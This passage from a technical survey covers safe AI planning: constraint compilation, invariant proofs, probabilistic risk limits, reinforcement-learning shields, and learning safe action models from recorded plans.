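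The experiments used action constraints as advice for the planner, not for safety. In the storage domain, hoists put crates into depots, and a crate left near the entrance can block later ones. The constraints required the hoists to fill the farthest places first and to lift each crate at most once. LAMA solved all 30 storage problems with this advice and 20 without it. Across all 160 problems, the number solved rose from 135 to 152 with advice. TCORE could express the same advice as constraints on states in only three of the five domains. On the 100 problems in those three domains, TCORE solved 86, PAC-C solved 92, and LAMA without advice solved 75. Well-chosen constraints can thus make planning easier by removing bad options, but they can also make plans longer, as they did in the storage and truck domains.

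Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2024), in *Dealing with Numeric and Metric Time Constraints in PDDL3*, extend TCORE to quantities. Suppose an aircraft must always have more than 10 units of fuel, and a flight uses 2. Regression replaces x, the amount of fuel, with x − 2 in the condition x > 10, which gives the flight the precondition x > 12. If the flight really uses 3 units, an aircraft with 12.5 units meets this precondition but lands with 9.5. A user who knows how large the error can be could ask for a bigger reserve. This isn't possible when the description omits an effect altogether. The reserve would also have to grow with the length of the plan, because after ten flights the tank could be 10 units below the prediction unless the crew read the gauge along the way and the planner updated its state.

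The new program, NTCORE, handles deadlines by adding a clock that counts actions. Suppose the robot must close the cover within seven steps of opening it. If the cover opens at step 5, the program records that step. If the cover is still open at step 12, no action can be applied and the plan may not end there, so the planner has to abandon it. Without a deadline, the same duty would only add a goal and would not prune the plan.

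Basic NTCORE adds conditions to every action, including actions that could never affect the constraint. An improved version, NTCORE+, skips the actions it can identify as irrelevant. For example, an action that only ever lowers x cannot make "x > 0" true. Finding exactly which actions can make a condition true is as hard as planning, so NTCORE+ uses quick tests that may fail to rule out some irrelevant actions. This is safe because it only adds unnecessary conditions. In one domain with a complex "always" constraint, NTCORE+ cut the average number of terms added to preconditions from about 1.8 million to 44,000.

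On 512 new problems, NTCORE+ solved 351, the basic version 289, OPTIC 71, MIPS-XXL 68 and SGPlan 35. OPTIC could not read the largest domain, which had 192 problems, and was unstable on some others. Excluding these domains, NTCORE+ still solved 156 problems and OPTIC 55. NTCORE+ was weaker in three domains that mostly involve true-or-false facts. MIPS-XXL solved 25 of the 40 purchasing problems and NTCORE+ only 12, but NTCORE+ solved 27 when combined with a different planner. The compiled problem is in a standard format, so users can switch planners without changing the constraints.

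In 2023 Bonassi and several co-authors also worked on goals in pure-past temporal logic, whose formulas refer only to the states a plan has already visited. One of their papers covers actions with more than one possible outcome.

### Invariants that a program can prove

A compiler prevents violations of a condition that some action could break. Other conditions hold after every action without a compiler, such as the blocks-world rule that the hand is never both empty and holding a block. Several programs find such invariants automatically. *Extracting Lifted Mutual Exclusion Invariants from Temporal Planning Domains* (Bernardini, Fagnani and Smith, 2017) describes a method for finding sets of facts of which at most one can be true at a time. A planner can then replace each set with a single variable. For instance, it can store a robot's position as one value instead of keeping a separate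 true-or-false fact for each place the robot might be. In the paper's tests, planners that use such variables ran significantly faster.

The *weight* of a set in a given state is the number of its facts that are true there. If the weight is at most 1 in the initial state and no action can raise it above 1, then by induction it is at most 1 in every state the planner can reach. To test an action, the program looks only at how its preconditions and effects bear on the set:

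| What the action does | Can the weight rise above 1? |
|---|---|
| Requires two or more facts in the set | No, because it is never applicable |
| Adds no fact in the set | No |
| Adds two or more | Yes |
| Requires one fact, deletes it and adds one | No |
| Requires one fact, leaves it true and adds another | Yes |
| Requires none, adds one, and deletes every other fact or requires it to be false | No |
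| Requires none, adds one, and does not mention some other fact | Yes |

The rows below the first apply to actions that require at most one fact in the set. In the blocks world, for example, the set could contain Handempty and Holding(x) for every block x. Pickup(A) and Stack(A, B) each replace one fact in the set with another, so both match the fourth row and the weight stays at 1. The program uses a *template*, in which a variable stands for the block, so a single check of Pickup(x) covers every block.

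If the proof fails, the program can identify the actions responsible. Suppose that at most one robot may be in a work cell, and that the action Enter(r) puts robot r in the cell. Enter(r) matches the last row because it adds one fact and does not mention the other robots. Leaving the cell passes because it adds nothing to the set. So only Enter needs a constraint, and regression produces the precondition that no other robot is in the cell.

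An action can also fail the test solely because of states that never occur, which Bernardini and colleagues consider impractical to identify. Adding a precondition to such an action does no harm, because the precondition is true in every state the planner can reach.

Actions that take time are harder to check, because other actions can start or finish while they are under way. In the floor-painting domain, a tile should never be in more than one of three conditions: clear, occupied by a robot or painted. A tile stops being clear when a robot starts to paint it and becomes painted when the robot finishes. Finishing fails the test on its own, because it adds "painted" without requiring or deleting any of the three conditions. It is safe only because it always follows the start, which leaves the tile in none of them.

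Checking an action's start and end as a pair is still not enough, because other actions can happen in between. Suppose train B can start to cross a section of track at any time but can finish only if train A is not on the section. If nothing happens in between, A cannot have been on the section when B started. But if A leaves while B is crossing, both trains were on the section for a while. Bernardini and colleagues therefore add conditions on which actions may overlap.

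They also suggest using the method to find mistakes in action descriptions. In a planning domain about planetary rovers, a rover's store should never be both full and empty. The program did not find that invariant, and this failure revealed an error in the description of the action "drop".

A failed proof can expose some mistakes in an action's description but not others. If the description of Pickup(A) omitted the deletion of Handempty, the action would match the fifth row of the table, the proof would fail and an expert could investigate. A missing addition can go undetected. Suppose that B is glued to A, so that picking up A also leaves the hand holding B, but the description lists only Holding(A). The action passes the test, and the program "proves" that the hand never holds two blocks. Nothing then prompts the expert to look at Pickup, and a planner that relies on the proof would not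 normally check the condition again.

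## Uncertain outcomes and shields built from a known model, 1994 to 2026

In most of the planning problems described so far, each action has a single result, so it either breaks a protected condition or it doesn't. Many real actions have several possible results. Suppose a robot hand drops the block in 10% of its pickup attempts, and the protected condition is that no block is on the floor. The planner's model correctly includes both results and their probabilities, but the planner still needs a rule for actions that might break the condition.

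The strictest rule rejects any action that could break the condition. The robot could then never pick up a block, so no task that involves moving one would have a plan. If the user accepts a small probability of violation, some actions become available again. The user must then decide whether the limit applies to each action separately or to everything the robot does in total.

### A limit on the whole plan

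*Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman and Boddy, 2013), the online copy of a 1994 paper, applies the limit to the whole plan. The user picks a number ε, and the planner looks for a plan that reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε. Goldman and Boddy took the idea from engineers who cannot state a full utility function for a risky system and instead specify a maximum chance of failure over some period of use. Their limit applies to reaching the goal, but it also covers protected conditions if breaking one counts as failure.

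Their planners produce *conditional plans*, which branch wherever an action or observation has several possible outcomes. The planner calculates a plan's probability of success by multiplying the outcome probabilities along each branch that reaches the goal, then adding the results. It can also calculate an upper bound on this probability for an unfinished plan, which helps it work on the most promising branch first. Once the probabilities of the finished branches add up to 1 − ε, it can ignore the rest.

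The multiplication is valid only if the outcomes are independent. In one example, a skier can drive to either of two resorts, each at the end of its own mountain road. There is a 10% chance of a blizzard. Each road is clear with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise, so the chance that the first road is clear is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.9091

If the first road is blocked, the skier tries the second. If the roads were blocked independently, both would be blocked only about 0.8% of the time. But a blizzard usually blocks both, so the true figure is about 8.1%, and Goldman and Boddy point out that planning for the second road raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point. With ε set at 0.05, a planner that had the correct probability for each road but assumed independence would wrongly accept this plan.

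Goldman and Boddy address this by building a network of dependencies alongside the plan, which records that both roads depend on the blizzard. The planner must then protect an unusual condition, the skier's ignorance. If a step's probabilities assume that the skier does not know about the blizzard, no earlier step may reveal it. Otherwise the plan could have the skier listen to weather reports until a favourable one came along.

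The method assumes that the agent always observes which outcome occurred, that its observations are never wrong, and that it knows the probability of every fact that is uncertain at the start. Goldman and Boddy were still implementing it when they wrote the paper, so they report no experiments.

### How small risks add up

An agent that acts step by step may have no complete plan to which a limit could apply. The simplest substitute is a limit on each step. But if the limit is 0.01 per step and the agent takes 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one violation can be as high as

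1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

To keep the risk of the whole run at 0.01, the designer would have to lower the limit to about 0.0001 per step and know the number of steps in advance. If the agent runs indefinitely and takes the same small risk at every step, it is almost certain to break the condition eventually.

Looking further ahead at each step does not solve the problem. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with only two choices. It can be pictured as a robot crossing a building site in three stages. At each of the first two stages, the robot can take a safe route or a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash. The last stage has a 10% chance of a crash whatever the robot does.

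| Shortcuts taken | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 19% |
| Both | 27.1% |

Suppose the limit is 20%. Before each shortcut, the robot calculates the chance of a crash from that point on if it takes the shortcut and then acts as safely as possible. At the first stage the chance is 19%, so it takes the shortcut. If it gets through, the chance at the second stage is again 19%, because the calculation leaves out the risk it has already survived, so it takes the second shortcut too. The chance of a crash over the whole crossing is 27.1%.

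The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a similar problem in 2006 for absolute moral rules, such as the rule against killing an innocent person. People are rarely certain whether an act would break such a rule, so a defender of the rule might say that it forbids only acts whose probability of breaking it is above some threshold. Jackson and Smith object that two acts can each be below the threshold while the chance that at least one of them breaks the rule is above it, so the rule would permit each act but forbid doing both.

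One response is to apply the threshold to whole plans, as Goldman and Boddy did, so that the robot may take either shortcut but not both. The drawback is that whether an action is allowed then depends on the robot's earlier actions as well as its current situation. At the start of the second stage, the robot may take the shortcut only if it took the safe route in the first.

Someone also has to decide where a plan begins and ends. If each of the robot's daily crossings of the site counts as a separate plan, the risks add up from day to day as before. If all its crossings count as one plan, the robot may use up its allowance in the first month and then have to refuse even slight risks.

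### When it is too late to avoid a violation

An agent that acts step by step can violate an invariant even when every action has a single, known result. For example, a vehicle on a line of cells numbered from 0 must never reach or pass cell 10. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by 1 or leave it unchanged, keeping it between 0 and 4, and it then moves forward by a number of cells equal to its new speed.

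Suppose the vehicle is at cell 7 with speed 3. It has not violated anything, and the one-step exclusion test still allows it to slow to speed 2 and move to cell 9. At the next step it can slow only to speed 1, which takes it to cell 10, a violation that was already unavoidable at cell 7. A planner that found this during search would backtrack and choose a different plan, but a vehicle that has already moved cannot undo its moves.

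The vehicle therefore has to avoid every state from which it can no longer stay safe. A *controlled invariant set* is a set of states from each of which the agent has some action that keeps it inside the set. If an action has several possible results, all of them must be in the set. The largest such set that contains only permitted states can be computed as follows:

1. Start with every state in which the protected condition holds.
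2. Remove each state in which every action has a possible result outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

With a finite number of states, this always comes to an end. For the vehicle it takes three rounds:

| Speed | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 2 | Removed in round 3 | Cells that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | None | None | None | 0 to 9 |
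| 2 | 9 | None | None | 0 to 8 |
| 3 | 8, 9 | 7 | None | 0 to 6 |
| 4 | 7, 8, 9 | 5, 6 | 4 | 0 to 3 |

Cell 7 at speed 3 stays in the set through the first round because slowing down leads to cell 9 at speed 2, which is still in the set at that point. The first round removes cell 9 at speed 2, so the second round removes cell 7 at speed 3.

Once the set is known, the agent needs to look only one step ahead. It allows an action if every possible result is in the set. This is the exclusion test with a stronger protected condition, "the state is in the set", which the agent can always satisfy. For example, at cell 6 with speed 3, the vehicle must slow down immediately and keep slowing until it stops at cell 9.

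The procedure uses the list of possible results but ignores their probabilities, which can make it far too cautious. Suppose the brakes fail 1% of the time, leaving the speed unchanged. They could fail every time, so from any moving state there is some chance of reaching cell 10. The procedure therefore removes all the moving states, and a stationary vehicle is never allowed to start. Yet a vehicle at cell 5 with speed 1 that brakes at every step would reach cell 10 only if the brakes failed five times in a row, which has a probability of one in ten billion.

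### The first shields for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning agents try bad actions while they learn, so they need protection during training as well as afterwards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed computing in advance which actions are safe and using a shield to block the rest.

They treat the computation as a game between the agent and its environment. At each turn the environment can produce any observation the model permits, and the agent then chooses an action. The agent wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The states from which it can always win form the *winning region*, which plays the same role as the controlled invariant set. Each state of the game also records the agent's progress through any rule that covers several steps, so the shield can enforce some trajectory constraints too.

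One of their examples is a tank that holds 100 litres of water and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The game for this problem has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow could add 6 litres. A test that covered only the next second would allow the agent to open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the valve could close.

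Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with an agent that has already finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. During training, however, the designer has to decide whether the agent receives a penalty for a blocked action or the reward that the replacement action earned. Neither option guarantees that the agent will stop choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

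The method requires a model that covers everything the environment might do that matters for safety. The model may be coarse and needs no probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule in any environment that fits the model. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, since it blocks an action only if, under the model, the agent might then be unable to prevent a violation.

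If the environment does something that the model rules out, this counts as a win for the agent in the game. The proof needs this convention because no shield can guarantee safety in an environment that may do anything. But once the agent has won, every action leads to a winning state, so a shield built this way stops blocking actions just when there is evidence that the model is wrong. A designer could have the agent stop and raise an alarm at that point, although stopping a moving vehicle may itself be unsafe.

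Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. They report that each shield took two seconds or less to compute, except the one for Seaquest, for which they give no time. None of the shielded agents broke a rule, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded agents also tended to learn faster, except in Seaquest, where the shield made no difference to performance. In the grid worlds, the model matched the environment exactly, so those tests do not measure how well a shield works when its model is inaccurate.

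### Shields that allow some risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, considered problems in which the agent cannot avoid all risk. They model the environment as a *Markov decision process*, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. For each action a, they calculate r(a), the chance of a violation if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible. If r* is the lowest such value among the available actions, their shield allows a when

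δ × r(a) ≤ r*

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, for example, the agent may take an action that is up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has something it can do.

A relative limit has the drawback of becoming looser as the situation gets more dangerous. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows a risk of up to 0.002 if the safest action has a risk of 0.001, and up to 0.6 if the safest action has a risk of 0.3. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any risk, unless δ is 0. The vehicle with unreliable brakes would still be unable to start, because not moving has no risk.

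Jansen and colleagues assume that the designer knows the layout of the environment and which positions are dangerous. They estimate how other moving agents behave from data, by counting their moves in smaller training layouts. To keep the calculation manageable, they leave out everything that does not affect safety, which made their models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. They report that shielded agents in the arcade game PAC-MAN and a simulated warehouse broke the rules less often and needed orders of magnitude fewer training episodes.

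In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) instead allow an action if its risk r(a) is at most a fixed limit δ. If no action meets the limit, the agent may take only the least risky ones. With δ = 0.001, the vehicle with unreliable brakes could start from cell 7, where the risk is 0.0001, but not from cell 8, where it is 0.01.

They tested this rule in a grid world where the agent has a 10% chance of slipping on certain tiles and can fall into lava. They trained agents with a limit of 0.01, with a limit of 0.001, and without a shield, five times each. Both groups of shielded agents earned high rewards early in training with only a few falls. The unshielded agents learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In a second test, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. They built the shield on the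 assumption that the opponent would always make the worst move for the agent, and they set the limit to 0. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent.

These tests give the shield ideal conditions, because Pranger and Könighofer generate the model automatically from the simulated environment's code. For any other environment, someone has to write the model and a program that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. The rule also judges each decision separately, so with a limit of 20% it would let the robot at the building site take both shortcuts.

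### Limiting the risk of a whole run

An ideal shield would keep the risk of the whole run within the limit and never interfere with an agent that is already within it. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems for which no such shield exists. Their example for a limit of 0.5 is an agent that ends up in one of two situations, each with probability 0.5. In each, it can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to cause a violation. The agent stays within the limit if it chooses the harmful action in only one of the situations, but exceeds it if it does so in both.

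The shield has information only about the situation that arises, not about what the agent would have done in the other. If it allows the harmful action in both situations, an agent that always takes that action will cause a violation every time. If it blocks the action in one of them, it interferes with an agent that would have taken the action only there and was within the limit. With a limit of 0, this difficulty does not arise, and the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues proposed has both properties.

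Heck and colleagues give up some of the agent's freedom to keep the guarantee. Their shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then checks other choices one at a time, each paired with the history that led to it, and permits a choice if the riskiest behaviour the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The choices can come from a log of past behaviour or from the agent's own previous runs. The order matters, because permitting a useless risk early can leave no room for a useful one later. The shield also must not add choices during a run, because it could then permit the harmful action in whichever situation arose, and the overall risk would exceed the limit.

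They tested several shields on a corridor with a pit, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks. The table shows results for agents trained to maximise reward without regard to safety. The first figure is the chance of a violation over the whole run, and the second is the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The per-step shield compares each action's risk with that of the safest action, and the run-level shield is the one Heck and colleagues built from logs.

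| Task and limit | No shield | Shield that allows no added risk | Per-step shield | Run-level shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2.0% | 0%, 2.0% | 10.0%, 20.2% |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 5.0%, 84.8% |
| Smaller drone task, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 20.7% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 65.6% |
| Larger drone task, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16.0% | 13.9%, 91.5% | 20.0%, 74.3% |

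The per-step shield often blocked either almost everything risky or nothing at all. It exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit. But in the larger drone task it was safer and less restrictive than the run-level shield, so a per-step limit can work well when it happens to suit the problem.

The run-level shield needs a lot of data because it decides separately for each history. For an agent that acted at random in the smaller drone task, it allowed no more actions than the shield that permits no added risk. A version that ignored the history allowed up to 81% of actions in the same test, compared with 72%, but was much more restrictive in some other tests.

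Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows the whole Markov decision process, including every probability. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the designer to know only the part that concerns safety, and gives a strict guarantee of safety during and after training. The method adds safety information to each state of the model, and the best policy in this enlarged model is also the best safe policy in the original.

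### Safe agents that get stuck

A shield can keep an agent safe but prevent it from finishing its task. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent to cross a small grid and then put new obstacles in its way. Without a shield, the agent followed its old route and hit an obstacle. A standard shield replaced unsafe moves with "stop", so the agent halted in front of the obstacle and stayed there.

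Their shield acts before the agent reaches the danger. It checks whether the agent's usual policy is safe for the next few steps. If not, the agent uses a model of its surroundings to simulate what would happen if the shield corrected every unsafe move, and uses the result to choose its next action. With no extra look-ahead, the agent still got caught in a loop. With one extra step, it got around the obstacles by routes that were on average 6.2% longer than the shortest. With two, the average fell to 4.6%, but computing time rose from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per move.

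Looking ahead did not help in another grid, where a gate on the agent's route stayed closed until the third time step. The agent with the standard shield waited at the gate and took the shortest possible time, while the predictive shield led to routes that were 5 to 7% longer. Jin and colleagues point out that waiting would have been a poor choice if the gate had stayed closed longer.

The method uses separate models for safety and performance. Jin and colleagues assume that someone supplies a reliable safety model and a fallback controller that can always keep the agent safe. The agent can learn the performance model during training and uses it to choose among routes. If the learned model is wrong, the agent may take a longer route or fail to arrive, but the shield still checks every move against the safety model.

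A reliable safety model can be very restrictive when other objects are moving. If an obstacle can move one cell per step in any of four directions, it could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of the largest grid they used. Designers may also not know the safety model in advance. Heck and colleagues mention shields that learn an approximate one while the agent is training.

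## Planning with action models learned from examples, 2017 to 2026

Most of the shields described so far use a model that a person wrote or that a program extracted from a simulator's code. In a new warehouse or office there may be no such model, only records of what people and robots have done there. A program can learn an action model from these records, and a planner can use it to check whether a plan preserves the protected conditions. The reliability of this check depends on what the learning program assumes about situations the records don't cover.

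### How a missing effect defeats the exclusion test

Suppose a robot fetches parcels from the street into a yard where someone keeps a dog. The protected condition is that the gate is shut. The model uses three facts: GateShut, Charged (the robot's battery is charged) and ParcelInside. In reality the robot pushes the gate open and leaves it open, so the correct description of Fetch is

- Preconditions: Charged
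- Add list: ParcelInside
- Delete list: GateShut

In the records, the gate happened to be open already each time the robot fetched a parcel, and it stayed open afterward. Because the records show no change in the gate, a learner that selects the simplest model consistent with them gives Fetch an empty delete list.

One day the gate is shut and the user asks for a parcel:

| | GateShut | Charged | ParcelInside |
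|---|---|---|---|
| Before Fetch | True | True | False |
| Predicted after Fetch | True | True | True |
| Actual result | False | True | True |

GateShut is true in the predicted state, so Fetch passes the exclusion test, and the planner returns a plan that lets the dog out. TCORE and dont-disturb constraints would not prevent this either, because they use the same incomplete delete list.

Many learning programs are designed only to find a model that is *consistent* with the records, meaning that it reproduces every recorded transition. The faulty description of Fetch is consistent, and *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) gives a more extreme example: a model with all the correct effects but no preconditions is consistent with any collection of successful plans, yet it lets the planner use actions in states where they will fail.

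### Learning only what the records prove

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, proposed a learner for cases where a failed plan is unacceptable. Their example is a team of nano-robots that deliver a drug inside a patient's body and probably cannot replan if something goes wrong. The learner is not allowed to experiment and receives only records of successful plans, which list each action and the states before and after it.

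A *literal* is a fact or its negation, and a state contains one literal for every fact. "Not GateShut" can therefore be a precondition or an effect. Juba and colleagues set out the reasoning as three rules. If action a leads from state s to state s′, then

1. a literal that is not in s is not a precondition of a;
2. a literal that is not in s′ is not an effect of a;
3. a literal that is in s′ but not in s is an effect of a.

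These rules usually leave some literals undecided. A literal that was true before every recorded use of an action may be a precondition or may have been true by coincidence. Stern and Juba's learner treats all such literals as preconditions. It counts a literal as an effect only if some record shows the action making it true, and it leaves out any action that never occurs in the records.

The gate was open before every recorded use of Fetch, so "not GateShut" becomes a precondition, and the planner cannot use Fetch while the gate is shut. If the learner later receives a record in which the robot opened a shut gate, rule 1 removes the precondition, but rule 3 adds "not GateShut" to the effects. The exclusion test then rejects Fetch. In both cases, the planner can no longer return the plan that lets the dog out.

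The learner produces a *safe action model*. A model is safe if, for every state s and every action a that the model allows in s,

- a is really applicable in s, and
- a really leads to the state that the model predicts.

Every recorded use of action a succeeded, so its real preconditions were true each time. The learned preconditions therefore include all of these, so any state that meets the learned preconditions also meets the real ones.

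Every learned effect is real, because some record shows it happening. But the learner may have missed a real effect *l* of an action *a*. Since *l* is an effect, it was true after every recorded use of *a*. No record shows *a* making *l* true, so *l* was also true before every recorded use, and the learner has made it a precondition. The model therefore allows *a* only when *l* is already true, so the missing effect doesn't change the result.

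By induction, a plan that works in a safe model also works in reality and passes through exactly the predicted states.

### Constraints that carry over to the real world

"Always P" depends only on the sequence of states, and with a safe model the real sequence matches the predicted one. If the planner keeps P true in every predicted state, P is therefore true in every real state. The same applies to dont-disturb and other trajectory constraints. In *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024) call such models safe partly because a planner can use them to enforce more conventional kinds of safety and be sure that these will hold during execution. Compiling "always P" into preconditions preserves the guarantee, because a safe model remains safe when its actions are restricted.

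The guarantee therefore holds even if the learned preconditions are much too strict and the effect lists are incomplete, because these errors never make a real violation look harmless. However, P must be expressible in the model's facts, and the planner must know the real initial state. The proof also assumes that the records show every fact correctly, that each action has a single predictable result, and that nothing else changes the world.

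### Plans that a safe model refuses

Suppose an action succeeds in only two recorded states, {p, q, r} and {p, q, not r}. Rule 1 eliminates r and "not r" as preconditions but leaves p and q. If the action needs only p, the model wrongly rules it out wherever q is false. The planner may be able to make q true first. If not, it may report that a solvable problem has no solution. One record of the action succeeding when q is false would correct the mistake.

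Conservative planning is therefore sound but incomplete. Juba and colleagues show that this incompleteness is unavoidable, because no model that can be proved safe using the same records allows more plans.

The refusals become rarer as the records accumulate. Juba and colleagues assume that the recorded plans solve problems drawn from the same probability distribution as the new ones. They prove that m recorded plans are enough if

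m ≥ (1/ε) × (2K ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

- ε is the acceptable chance that the model cannot solve a new problem that has a solution.
- δ is the acceptable chance that the records are so unrepresentative that the model misses this target.
- K measures the size of the domain. For each action, it counts the ways to fill in each kind of fact with the objects that the action names, and it adds up these counts.

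In the proof, a model that is too strict for more than a fraction ε of the plans remains after m independent records with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 3^(2K) models, because each possible precondition or effect can require a fact to be true, require it to be false or not mention it.

In their example, trucks move packages between locations using the actions Move, Load and Unload. K is 6 because the example leaves out the facts that record where a package is when it is not on a truck. Setting ε and δ to 5% then gives a bound of 324 plans. With those facts included, K is 8 and the bound is 412. The number of trucks, packages and locations does not affect the bound, because the learner treats every use of Move as evidence about the same general action. The 2017 learner treated driving from A to B and driving from B to C as unrelated actions, so its bound for one truck, one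 package and three locations is about 7,300 plans.

These numbers concern only how useful the model is. The model is safe after a single record, though it may then allow very few actions. The bound also guarantees less when a user adds a new constraint, because if most of the recorded plans broke P, a plan that keeps P true may need actions in states that no record covers.

In practice the learner needed far fewer records. Juba and colleagues tested it on twelve domains from planning competitions. It recovered the real action model from one recorded plan in eleven of them and from two in the other. FAMA, a learner with no safety guarantee, never needed fewer records. On the largest floor-painting problem, FAMA needed 52 recorded transitions and the safe learner needed 16. But these domains have at most seven actions each, and the researchers stopped when the learned model matched the real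 one. A user who lacks the real model cannot check for that match.

Generalising across objects can also create ambiguity. Suppose the only record of Send(x, y) shows Ann sending a message to herself, after which Ann's light comes on. The action may turn on the sender's light, the recipient's or both. An extended version of the learner creates variants of the action that apply only when all these possibilities have the same result, for example when the sender and recipient are the same person. The number of variants can grow exponentially.

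### When the planner finds no plan

If a planner with a safe model reports that there is no plan, the user cannot tell whether the protected condition rules out every solution or the model was learned from too few records. Stern and Juba's analysis can be used to estimate how often such reports are wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 problems have a solution and ε is 5%. The planner may then fail on 45 of the solvable problems as well as the 100 unsolvable ones, in which case 31% of its "no plan" reports would be wrong. Reducing this to 5% would require an ε of about 0.6%, which takes between eight and nine times as many records.

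Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, address this by learning a *complete* model alongside the safe model, which they call *sound*. The complete model allows everything the records have not ruled out. Plans made with it may fail, but it contains every transition that is possible in the real world, so if it has no plan that keeps P true, no such plan exists. If it has such a plan and the sound model does not, more records might help.

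Failed actions can also refine the complete model. After the two records with p and q, the real preconditions could be p, q, both or neither. Suppose the action then fails in a state where p is false and q is true. Of the two candidates, only p is false there, so p must be a precondition. With enough examples, the two models converge on the true one.

Collecting examples of those failures can be risky, though. Aineto and Scala represent a failed attempt as having no resulting state, but a real one may have effects of its own, including a violation of P. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) presents NOAM, a learner that also maintains a safe model and an optimistic one, and chooses actions expected to be informative. An action that only the optimistic model allows has no safety guarantee, so an agent with a protected condition would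 need another safeguard while it explores.

### Conditional effects and quantities

The proof of safety assumes that an action's effects occur every time the agent uses it. In their 2024 paper on conditional effects, Mordoch and colleagues consider a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction only in patients with a rare blood type. Suppose the reaction also requires the patient to be short of sleep, and the records show no reaction in a well-rested patient with the rare blood type or in a tired patient without it. Under the basic rules, neither blood type nor sleep is then a precondition, so the model allows the medicine for a tired patient with the rare blood type and predicts no reaction.

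Their learner, Conditional-SAM, lists the combinations of conditions that might trigger each effect and crosses off those that the records rule out. No record covers a tired patient with the rare blood type, so this combination stays on the list, and the model does not allow the medicine for such patients. Conditional-SAM also learns effects on every object that meets a condition. For example, it could learn that everything on a wagon moves when the wagon does, which would cover the bomb in Dennett's robot story.

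The user has to tell Conditional-SAM the largest number of conditions, n, that can trigger an effect together. If the user sets n to 1 in the medicine example, the pair never appears on the list, and the model allows the harmful dose. A higher n is safer, but the number of records needed grows exponentially with n, and Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe learner can avoid this.

Using models learned by Conditional-SAM, planners solved every test problem in three of six domains, 25% in CityCar, 16% in Briefcase and none in Nurikabe. In CityCar and Briefcase, the learned preconditions were so complicated that planners ran past the 60-second limit or exhausted the computer's resources. Excessive caution was not the main difficulty, because the learned preconditions were satisfied in at least 99% of the recorded cases where the real ones were. More records made CityCar harder because they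 added an action with complex effects that was missing from the first record.

Numeric preconditions need a different approach. Suppose flights have succeeded with 20 and with 50 units of fuel. If the real precondition is a linear inequality, such as "at least 15 units", every amount between 20 and 50 must also be enough, so a safe learner can allow that range and forbid the rest. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) describes N-SAM, which forbids an action in every state until it has at least n + 1 suitably varied records of that action, where n is the number of variables in the domain. An improved version, N-SAM*, allows each action in at least some states after one record.

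Both versions are safe only if the calculations have no numerical error, so a user who protects a minimum amount of fuel would still need to add a reserve.

### Incomplete, noisy and unpredictable records

Suppose the robot's camera does not always show the gate. One record shows the gate shut before Fetch but does not show it afterwards. Rule 1 would remove "not GateShut" from the preconditions, but the learner has not seen whether Fetch opened the gate. The model would then allow Fetch with the gate shut and predict that it stays shut. *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) prevents this by applying the rules to a literal only when the record shows it both before and after the action.

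This learner, PI-SAM, needs more recorded plans. Le and colleagues assume that each fact the learner needs to see is visible both before and after the action with probability at least η. Under this assumption, the required number of plans is multiplied by 1/η. If every fact is independently visible half the time, η is 1/4 and the number quadruples. If a fact is never visible, no safe model can allow any action, because the fact or its negation might be a precondition of every action.

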